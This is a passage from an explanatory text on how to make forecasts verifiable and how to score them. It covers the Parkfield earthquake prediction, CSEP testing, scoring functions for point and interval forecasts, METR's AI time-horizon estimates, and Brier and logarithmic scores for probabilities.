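Jackson's sample forecast also gives a date for checking the result, 1 July 1997, because seismologists revise their catalogs. Without that date, an earthquake listed at 6.0 in January and 5.9 in June could count as a hit or a miss, depending on when the judge looked.

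Several short windows can add up to a long one. Jim Berkland, a retired county geologist, issued monthly earthquake predictions for California based on the positions of the sun and moon. According to *Can Jim Berkland Predict Earthquakes?* (Hunter, 2006), his windows lasted eight days, and most months had two possible windows, of which he used one. One window covers about a quarter of a month, so about a quarter of all earthquakes will fall inside it by chance. If his admirers also count the second window, about half will fall inside one of the two.

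The same problem arises with place. Vladimir Keilis-Borok, whose group made the failed 2004 prediction for southern California, had earlier helped develop M8, a method for declaring five-year alarms in large circles on the map. Its alarms apparently covered 39 of 44 strong earthquakes while taking up only 20% of the available space and time. Jackson objected that strong earthquakes cluster in a small part of the map, so declaring alarms at random times in the most active places would also have some success.

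Keilis-Borok's 2004 earthquake prediction could be checked because it had a firm deadline. Lee (2004), in *Predicted California quake never occurs*, reported that people from the Mojave Desert to eastern San Diego County had braced for an earthquake by 5 September. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck central California 23 days after that date, too late, too small and too far north to count. If the forecast had been for "a big earthquake in California soon," many people would have called it a success.

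### When the forecaster changes the forecast

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but the record should keep the earlier ones. Suppose someone says on 1 January that there is an 80% chance a bridge will open by the end of the year, then lowers this to 30% on 1 October, and the bridge does not open. The record should show a poor forecast made twelve months ahead and a better one made three months ahead. If only the last forecast counted, the forecaster could score very well by waiting until 30 December to revise. To get a single score, a judge can weight each forecast by the number of days it stood, here 273 and 92.

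The same applies when an AI company revises its safety framework: the old version should stay on record with its dates.

Some methods have to revise their forecasts constantly. A large earthquake sets off aftershocks within minutes, so a forecast from the day before is immediately out of date. Jackson proposes writing the update rules in advance and letting a program apply them, with no other adjustments. He also asks forecasters to say beforehand what would end the test. For example, a prediction might expire with the first earthquake that satisfies it, or be renewed to predict another.

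### The Parkfield prediction

The best-known test of a dated earthquake forecast took place at Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985) argued in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* that these were repeats of one "characteristic" earthquake, with the same stretch of fault breaking in much the same way each time.

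The 1934 earthquake did not fit, because it came about a decade too early. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a smaller shock had set it off prematurely. They left it out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

*T* = 1836.2 + 21.7*n*,

where *T* is the year and *n* numbers the earthquakes, with 1857 as the first. The next earthquake was the seventh, and *n* = 7 gives early 1988. Their 95% interval was 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, and they concluded that the earthquake should come before 1993. In their model an earthquake could be early but never late, since strain built up at a steady rate until the fault had to break.

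The issue date is well documented. *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1985) covers a November 1984 meeting and has a paper by Bakun and Lindh on the experiment attached. The US Geological Survey announced the forecast on 5 April 1985, with endorsement from a federal and a state review council, and *Science* printed the full paper on 16 August.

The forecast's terms were inconsistent. Bakun and Lindh wrote "before 1993," but their interval ran until about March 1993. The USGS announcement, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), gave the window as 1985–1993, which could include all of 1993. It put the magnitude at 5.5 to 6 and the probability at "over 90 percent," whereas Bakun and Lindh gave magnitude 6 and 95%. People would have disputed whether a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in February 1993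 fulfilled the forecast.

In October 1992, with about two months left, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Parkfield triggered the highest alert. That alert meant a 37% chance of the predicted earthquake within 72 hours, but the earthquake did not come. The USGS later noted that the alert probabilities depended on the 95% long-term forecast, so its scientists had to re-estimate them when that forecast failed. The last day of 1993 passed without the earthquake, so the forecast had failed on every reading of the deadline.

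### What the miss refuted

Everyone agreed that the earthquake was late, but they disagreed about how much else had failed. LibreTexts is too generous in calling the forecast "sort of, but not exactly, a failure" because a 5% chance does sometimes come up. The 5% came from scatter in the dates and assumed that the model was right, and the model did not allow a late earthquake.

A working group that reviewed the experiment similarly concluded, in the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, that the model was too simple. It said that Bakun and Lindh should have allowed for the chance that the model's assumptions were wrong, which would have widened the window. But it still thought Parkfield was the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake with instruments, and put the chance of one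 there at about 10% a year.

In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, James Savage (1993) argued that the forecast's window had been wrong from the start. He pointed out that the 95% interval allowed for error on both sides, although by 1985 everyone knew that the earthquake had not come early. If the interval had allowed for error only on the late side, it would have ended in October 1991. Savage also objected to leaving out the 1934 earthquake, and argued that even if an earthquake had occurred within the window, there would have been better explanations for it than this model.

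Other estimates of the chance were much lower:

| Estimate | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh | Before 1993 | 95% |
| Savage, counting 1934 | 1985 to the end of 1992 | 60%, give or take 20 points |
| Steven Ward | 1985 to the end of 1992 | 32% |
| Random earthquakes every 22 years on average | Any ten years | 37% |

The second figure comes from Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*. The third is from Ward, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, whom the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted as saying that short records tend to look more regular than they are. The last is Jackson's. Savage's central figure implies a 40% chance of no earthquake, eight times the 5% that Bakun and Lindh gave. The years without an earthquake are therefore decent evidence for his view over theirs. But the critics'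 figures have a problem with their issue dates too, because Savage published his when the window had been open for six years, and Ward gave his in December 1992, when it had almost closed.

The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, from the network that monitors California's earthquakes, compares it with the forecast and the earlier shocks:

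| | Expected from the forecast or earlier earthquakes | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Within about five years of 1988 | September 2004 |
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Place | The Parkfield section of the fault | The same section |
| Direction of rupture | Northwest to southeast | Southeast to northwest |
| Foreshock | Magnitude 5, 17 minutes before, as in 1934 and 1966 | None |

NASA Earth Observatory wrote that although the earthquake was a decade late, "its magnitude and behavior fulfilled the prediction." The magnitude did, but the rupture didn't run in the predicted direction and there was no foreshock. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that the forecast was too vague to count as a prediction, and that a simple assumption of random earthquakes would have led people to expect something like the 2004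 event anyway.

The idea of characteristic earthquakes survived in a looser form. CISN notes that current models allow much more irregular timing, and that the 2004 earthquake was not late under those models. Jackson and Kagan reply that models with more adjustable parts are harder to prove wrong. They have a point, though the working group had also asked for a wider window. The group's figure of 10% a year held up reasonably well. If the chance stayed constant from the start of 1993, there was about a 70% chance of an earthquake by the time one came. However, the group set no date by which the lack of an earthquake would have shown its figure to be wrong.

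The time-predictable model, a rival theory, did no better. It holds that the next earthquake comes once the fault has built up as much strain as the last one released. Stanford News reported that Jessica Murray and Paul Segall had applied it to Parkfield and found that the earthquake should have come between 1973 and 1987. They made this hindcast about fifteen years after that window closed, but it can still count against the model, because it is hard to see how knowing the outcome would have led them to a wrong date. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, add that a related model, which estimates an earthquake's size from the time since the last one, predicted a larger earthquake than the one in 2004. They say one clear benefit of the 1985 forecast was that scientists had put so many instruments at Parkfield that the 2004 earthquake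 became the best recorded in the world.

### Lodging forecasts before the data arrive

At Parkfield, scientists argued about the terms of the forecast after they knew the result. Seismologists have since built testing centers to settle the terms before the results come in. From April 2002, Kagan and Jackson posted earthquake probabilities on a public website, so a critic in Moscow could score them against the catalog. He concluded that their method could predict aftershocks but did no better than guessing for main shocks. However, the forecasters still ran their own method on their own website, and the critic chose his own test.

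The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that began in 2007, records when each forecast was made and sets when it falls due, instead of leaving either to the forecasters. It grew out of a five-year test in California that started in January 2006. Seismologists divided the state and its surroundings into squares a tenth of a degree on a side. Each team stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected in each square over the five years, broken down by magnitude.

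A CSEP test runs in roughly this order:

1. The organizers fix the region, the period, the range of magnitudes, the earthquake catalog and the statistical tests.
2. Each team lodges its forecast with a testing center. For a long period this can be a table of numbers. For daily forecasts it is a computer program, because the numbers have to change after each new earthquake.
3. The center runs the programs on its own computers and stores the forecasts with their dates. The teams can't adjust them.
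4. When the catalog is ready, the center applies the same tests to every forecast.

The early tests follow methods that Jackson described in 1996. One compares the total number of earthquakes with the number the model predicted. If a model predicts ten and the catalog shows twenty, that is evidence against the model, because a count that high would have only about a 0.3% chance if the model were right. Another test calculates the probability, under the model, of the whole pattern of squares with and without earthquakes. A third compares that probability with the one from a rival model, such as one in which earthquakes occur at random at their past rate.

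This covers nearly all six parts of a verifiable forecast, including the named source and judge that seismologists had once left out. It is also slow, because large earthquakes are rare and the testing center has to wait for them. If a team finds a mistake in its program halfway through, it can submit a corrected version, but this counts as a new forecast, with a record that starts on the day the center receives it.

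## Stating the error: what a point forecast means and how wide its range is

If a forecaster predicts a maximum of 31 degrees for tomorrow and the temperature peaks at 31.2, the forecast is, strictly speaking, wrong. So is nearly every single-number forecast of a continuous quantity. Judging such a forecast requires a tolerance, such as one degree either way, or a score based on the size of the error.

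With a tolerance of one degree, errors of 0.1 and 0.9 degrees count as equally good, and an error of 1.1 degrees counts as a complete failure. Scores make finer distinctions, but the best number to give depends on the score, so a forecaster needs to know which score will be used.

### Which number to give

Suppose a plumber thinks a repair will take 1, 2, 3, 4 or 40 hours, all equally likely. (It takes 40 if she has to dig up the floor.) Her median, the middle value, is 3 hours. Her mean, the average of the five, is 10 hours, although she doesn't expect the job to take anything close to 10. Either number could be her "forecast," and the better one depends on how her customer measures the miss:

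| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (median) | 8.2 | 275 |
| 10 hours (mean) | 12 | 226 |

Absolute error is the size of the miss. Squared error multiplies the miss by itself, so one large miss outweighs many small ones. The median always gives the lowest expected absolute error, and the mean the lowest expected squared error. A customer deciding whether to wait at home might prefer the median, 3, while a firm setting a flat price for hundreds of such repairs needs the mean, 10.

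Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that there are only two sound ways to ask for a single-number forecast. One is to name the feature of the probability distribution that the forecaster should report, such as the mean, the median or another quantile (a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below). The other is to tell the forecaster the scoring function in advance. The usual practice is to ask for "a forecast" and then grade it with some popular error measure, which Gneiting calls "not a meaningful endeavor."

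He demonstrates this with a simulated asset whose daily price is highly volatile. Each day's price is the square of a random number from a bell curve centered on zero. The variance *v* of the bell curve changes from day to day:

*v* today = 0.20 × (yesterday's price) + 0.75 × (yesterday's *v*) + 0.05.

Over the long run the price averages 1. Three forecasters predict it one day ahead. The statistician knows the formula and forecasts the true mean for the day, which is *v*. The optimist forecasts 5 every day, and the pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. After 100,000 days their average errors are as follows, with lower numbers being better:

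| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician, told the score in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician easily has the lowest squared error. But the pessimist, despite knowing nothing, has a slightly lower absolute error than she does, and the optimist has a lower relative error.

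She loses because she reported the mean, while the judges scored forecasts by absolute error, which favors the median. On most days the price is far below its mean, and its median is only 0.455*v*. When she knows that the score is absolute error, she reports the median and comfortably beats the pessimist.

Absolute percentage error divides the miss by the outcome. A forecast of 100 when the outcome is 50 is off by 100%, while a forecast of 50 when the outcome is 100 is off by 50%. Low forecasts therefore do better, and in the simulation the best strategy is to forecast a price near zero every day. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this measure has a reason to forecast low. Relative error divides by the forecast instead, which favors high forecasts. Many companies use absolute percentage error. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used it to judge forecasts and only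 9% used squared error.

### Features that no score can test alone

A scoring function is consistent for a feature if forecasters who report that feature truthfully can expect to score at least as well as with any other number. This differs from Murphy's "consistency," though a consistent score encourages that too. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. For the 90% quantile, a consistent score can penalize each unit of outcome above the forecast nine times as much as each unit below it.

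A feature is elicitable if some score makes the truthful report the single best answer. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is not elicitable. Suppose a score did elicit it. A forecaster who is certain that the outcome will be 0 has a variance of 0, so reporting 0 must score best when the outcome is 0. By the same reasoning, reporting 0 must also score best when the outcome is 10. If she instead thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely, her expected score is the average of her scores for those two outcomes, so reporting 0 is still best. But her true variance is 25, so she would get the best expected score by reporting a false value.

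This matters in finance, where a popular measure of risk is the expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Gneiting points out that this is not elicitable either, so if two analysts report only their expected shortfalls, no score can reliably pick out the better one. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that under mild conditions a score can test the expected shortfall if the analysts also report the loss at which the worst 5% begins. Similarly, a score can test the variance if the forecaster also gives the mean.

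### Ranges and their price

A prediction interval shows how far off a forecast might be by giving a range and a stated probability that the range will contain the future value, such as a 90% chance of a maximum temperature between 28 and 34 degrees. Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. If the stated probabilities are right, 90% intervals will have about 90% coverage over many forecasts.

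A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% coverage with ranges that contain no information about the weather, by announcing a range of minus a million to plus a million degrees on nine days out of ten and a range of 900 to 901 degrees on the tenth.

The interval score, from Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

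score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score.

| 90% interval | Score if the outcome is 15 | Score if the outcome is 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 |
| 5 to 30 | 25 | 25 |
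| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The narrow interval scores best when it contains the outcome, but gets a heavy penalty when it misses by 3. The interval from 0 to 1,000 is almost certain to contain the outcome, but someone planning for that outcome learns almost nothing from it, and it scores very badly whatever happens.

With the multiplier 2/α, a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the interval she believes. Suppose she raises the top of a 90% interval by one unit. The extra width adds 1 to her penalty in every case, but she avoids 20 if the outcome lies beyond the new top. Raising the top therefore lowers her expected penalty as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. (The small chance that the outcome lands within the extra unit hardly changes the calculation.) She should stop when she sees a 5% chance of an outcome above the interval, and the same reasoning leaves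 a 5% chance below it.

The score therefore assumes that the interval leaves out the same probability at each end. If the error can go in only one direction, as at Parkfield, the forecaster should give a one-sided range and say so. Forecasters can also publish several ranges at once. Teams that forecast COVID-19 for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, which let readers see most of the distribution.

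### A range around the present

Some published ranges describe the uncertainty in an average and do not forecast a single outcome. Suppose a commuter times 100 trips to work, and they average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 28 to 32 minutes, while a 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's trip runs from about 10 to 50. Timing more trips would narrow the confidence interval toward zero, but the prediction interval would stay wide because traffic varies from day to day.

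People often confuse the two when they read charts of AI progress, and the best-known of these comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 50% is a success rate, and has nothing to do with how confident METR is. METR's method has four main steps:

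1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where there are too few successes, an expert estimates the time.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. In its formula the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.
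4. To get an interval, a computer draws a new set of tasks and attempts at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the answers form the confidence interval.

The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is very wide for a model already in use. The upper end is especially uncertain because no task in the set took longer than 30 hours, so the model failed few tasks that could show the limit of its ability.

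Adding longer tasks helps narrow the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### What the interval leaves out

METR's interval covers the luck of which tasks are in the set, but not every way the estimate could be wrong. In March 2026 METR (2026) went through the main sources of error for recent models:

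| Source of error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | No |

Most of the alternative methods gave estimates inside the published intervals, but METR still considered the choice of tasks the largest problem. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

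The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by only 14%. A shared error would matter more. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages ignore, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The known biases therefore don't all point the same way, so we can't conclude that the published figures are too high.

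A confidence interval is also harder to verify than a prediction interval. Anyone can check a temperature forecast against a thermometer the next day, but no one can directly observe a model's true time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the quantity on METR's chart as a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement. A better set of tasks can produce a better estimate, but that estimate will also have an interval. If a company promised to act once a model's horizon passed 20 hours, an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours would not show whether the company had to act.

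By May 2026 METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since built harder ones. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

### From an estimate to a forecast

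It is tempting to extend the line. If the horizon is 27 hours now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

27 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours.

With *d* = 3.6, this gives about 272 hours after a year. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found a slightly longer doubling time of about 129 days in METR's data since 2023, which would give about 192 hours. The gap grows with lead time. After three years, the two doubling times give about 27,600 and 9,700 hours.

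A forecaster can't just carry today's confidence interval along the line. The growth rate is uncertain too, and its error builds up with every month of lead time. New models also land above or below the trend. Suppose that today's estimate is good to within a factor of 2, as METR's intervals often are, that the doubling time could be off by 10%, about the most that it moved in any of ErnestScribbler's variations, and that individual models stray from the trend by a factor of 1.5. (The last figure is invented, and treating all three as 95% ranges is a simplification.)

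| | Now | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in today's estimate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2 |
| Error in the growth rate | None | Factor of 1.26 | Factor of 2 |
| Scatter around the trend | None | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Combined error | Factor of 2 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 2.9 |
| Range in hours | 14 to 54 | 118 to 627 | 9,600 to 80,000 |

The combined error is smaller than the product of the three error factors because independent errors partly cancel. The one-year errors are 1, 0.33 and 0.58 doublings. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3.

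Malo and colleagues leave uncertainty about the choice of tasks out of their projection bands, so the bands are too narrow to serve as prediction intervals for the horizon. They are otherwise careful, describing the projections as an extrapolation and including a dated check against later models.

Even the wider ranges in the table depend on the trend continuing. According to Cotra, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If growth returned to that pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to less than 108 hours in a year, below the range of 118 to 627. The chance of such a slowdown can't be calculated within the model, so the forecaster has to judge it and widen the range accordingly, which the Parkfield forecasters failed to do.

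A doubling may also not always mean the same thing. Nguyen and Fithian accept that growth has been exponential, but they found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cotra wonders whether time horizons make sense for projects of several weeks, since people can usually split those into shorter tasks.

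On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. She gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. This is the kind of forecast Gneiting asks for, because whoever scores it knows what each number means.

Her range looks much tighter than METR's range for Opus 4.6, which is odd for a forecast eleven months ahead. Part of the explanation is that 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her 95% interval would have been roughly 8 to 77 hours, about as wide as METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6. If METR's measurement at the end of the year were equally noisy, that noise would account for nearly all of her range, leaving very little room for doubt about AI progress itself. She may reasonably have expected METR to have better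 tasks by then.

In March, after seeing the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median and well inside her range, although it comes from a harder set of tasks and a new model could still raise it before the year ends. With a result of 27 hours, the January forecast has an interval score of 25, the width of its range. With a result of 100 hours, it would have scored 25 + 5 × 60 = 325, because each hour outside a 60% interval adds 5. The March guess can't receive an interval score because it has no upper limit and no probability.

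## Judging probabilities: what one outcome shows and how many are needed

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the day stays dry. If 70% was exactly right, three in ten such days will be dry, so one dry day is only weak evidence against her forecast, though many people would say she was wrong. A wet day would also have been only weak evidence in her favor. Bosse and colleagues explain this as a sampling problem, since the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we observe only one draw from it, a yes or a no.

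One draw is still some evidence. To measure it, compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Against a rival who knows nothing and always says 50%, the evidence comes out like this:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 to 1 for the forecaster | 1.7 to 1 for the rival |
| 99% | 2 to 1 for the forecaster | 50 to 1 for the rival |
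| 100% | 2 to 1 for the forecaster | Refutes the forecast |

A forecast of 1% is a 99% forecast that the event won't happen, so the same figures apply in reverse. Moving from 70% to 99% helps a forecaster very little when she is right and hurts her a great deal when she is wrong. But even 50 to 1 does not refute a forecast, since one in a hundred 99% forecasts should fail. *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* notes that usually no outcome strictly contradicts a statistical hypothesis. This was awkward for the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

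### Treating the very improbable as impossible

In practice, mathematicians long assumed that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, would not happen. If it did, they rejected the hypothesis that made it so improbable. This rule is called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century French scholar Antoine Augustin Cournot, although *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* traces the idea back to Jacob Bernoulli and says the name came into use only after the Second World War.

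The principle has two forms, which *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) calls strong and weak. Under the strong form, an improbable event will not happen on a particular trial, while under the weak form, such events happen only rarely over many trials. Only the strong form lets a single outcome refute a forecast of 1% or 99%, and neither form helps judge a forecast of 70%.

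An obvious objection is that improbable events happen all the time. If a million people each hold one lottery ticket, the winner had a one-in-a-million chance. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot’s Principle*, wonders why nobody seems to have pressed this objection before the 1960s. Singling out the event in advance answers it, because a person who names one ticket before the draw will almost certainly not see it win. But *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that the problem returns if people name too many events. Suppose 100 forecasters each give 1% to a different, unrelated event, and all of them have the odds exactly right. The chance that at least one of the events happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so at least one forecaster will probably look wrong despite having made no mistake.

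Another difficulty is deciding how to describe the outcome. Any exact sequence of heads and tails in 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, so a careless use of the rule would reject the fair coin whatever happened. The philosopher Donald Gillies answered that an outcome should count against a hypothesis only if it is also improbable compared with the most likely outcome. All exact sequences are equally probable, so none counts against a fair coin. If the outcome is instead described by the number of heads, 20 heads does count against a fair coin, because its probability is about one in a million, compared with about 18% for 10 heads, the most likely number.

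Gillies's repair does not answer the objection in *From Observations to Hypotheses* that an outcome can be improbable under a hypothesis without making the hypothesis improbable. The paper's example is a medical test. Suppose an HIV test detects every infection but wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy people, and one person in 1,000 is infected. Among 100,000 people picked at random, the test flags all 100 who are infected and about 500 who are not. A positive result is very improbable for a healthy person, yet five out of six people who get one are healthy. Likewise, when a 99% forecast fails, the forecaster was probably unlucky if she has made thousands of good forecasts, and probably overconfident if she has no record.

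Shafer proposes testing forecasters by betting. A critic treats each forecast as an offer of odds, starts with one imaginary dollar, never adds more, and places every bet before seeing the outcome. The more money the critic makes, the worse the forecaster looks. If the forecasts are right, the chance of ever turning the dollar into $100 is at most 1 in 100.

The betting test also works for forecasts of 70%, provided there are enough of them. Suppose the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day and the critic suspects that the true chance is 50%. The critic starts with $1 and each day bets half the money on rain and half on no rain. At the forecaster's odds, each dollar becomes 0.5/0.7, or 71 cents, after a wet day and 0.5/0.3, or $1.67, after a dry one. If half the days are wet, the critic has about $5.70 after 20 days and $78 after 50. Shafer says that how much money it takes to discredit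 someone depends partly on the reputation of the players. Setting that amount requires judgment, as does choosing how small a "very small probability" must be.

### Scores for a series of forecasts

The usual way to grade a series is to score each forecast and take the average. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores

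(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

−ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains, and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

Lower is better for both. (Brier's original version also counts the error on "no rain," which doubles every figure, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version they are looking at.)

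Both scores are proper, meaning that honesty gives the best expected result. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *r*, her expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the last term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, but the first term is zero only if she announces what she believes. Scoring by the absolute difference between probability and outcome would instead reward false certainty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by announcing 70% and only 0.30 by announcing 100%.

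The two proper scores penalize extreme mistakes very differently. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 99.99% gets almost exactly 1. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2, and a failed forecast of 100% scores infinity, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. The logarithmic score therefore suits people who care about the difference between a risk of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand. The Brier score penalizes a forecast less if a typing error makes it too extreme.

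Both scores need a point of comparison to be meaningful. JWGFVR defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, such as the long-run average. In Bosse and colleagues' test, 29% of the questions that resolved yes or no came out yes. A person who forecast 30% every time, about the usual share of yes outcomes on Metaculus, would have had a Brier score of 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, which is 35% lower, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, only 13% lower.

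### Calibration and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Suppose two people forecast rain for the same 100 days, of which 50 turn out wet:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Wet days | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Beth | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0.09 |
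| Beth | 10% | 50 | 5 | 0.09 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann's forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a wedding. Beth can separate wet days from dry ones, which weather scientists call resolution (a different sense from the resolution of a question). JWGFVR notes that forecasts can have resolution even when they are wrong. If Beth had mixed up her labels and said 10% before the wet spells and 90% before the dry ones, her score would have been terrible, but anyone who noticed the mistake could have reversed her forecasts and used them.

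Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler argued in 1987 that all the evidence on forecast quality is in the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, or how often each forecast went with each outcome. For Beth, this is a table of four numbers: 45, 5, 5 and 45. It rained on 45 of the 50 days she gave 90%, which shows her calibration. Grouping the days by outcome instead shows how well she told wet days from dry ones, since she had given 90% to 45 of the 50 wet days. Any single score compresses the table, so two quite different tables can produce the same score.

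Even the full table can mislead if it pools unlike cases, as JWGFVR warns. A forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 winter days and 100 summer days. If it rains on 50 of the winter days and 90 of the summer days, the total is 140 of 200 days, exactly 70%, although her forecast was badly off in both seasons.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a forecaster has said 60% many times, and a critic thinks the events really happen 70% of the time. The number of outcomes needed to settle the matter depends on two choices. The critic might accept a 5% risk of rejecting the forecasts if 60% is right, and want an 80% chance of catching the error if the truth is 70%. These are common conventions in statistics, and they correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations on a bell curve. One outcome has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490 if the chance is 60%, and √(0.7 ×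 0.3) = 0.458 if it is 70%. The number of independent outcomes is then

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.490 + 0.84 × 0.458) / (0.70 − 0.60)]² ≈ 180.

With 180 outcomes the critic expects 108 events if the forecaster is right and 126 if the critic is right, and rejects the forecasts at about 121 or more. (The critic would also reject them if there were surprisingly few events.)

| Forecast | True frequency | Independent outcomes needed |
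|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | About 50 |
| 60% | 70% | About 180 |
| 65% | 70% | About 700 |
| 1% | 2% | About 1,000 |

Halving the gap between two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to tell them apart. A daily rain forecaster can collect 180 outcomes in six months, while someone who makes one forecast a year about the economy would need 180 years. The last row shows a problem for anyone who forecasts disasters, because a 2% risk is twice as large as a 1% risk, yet it takes about a thousand trials to distinguish them.

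### Finley's tornadoes

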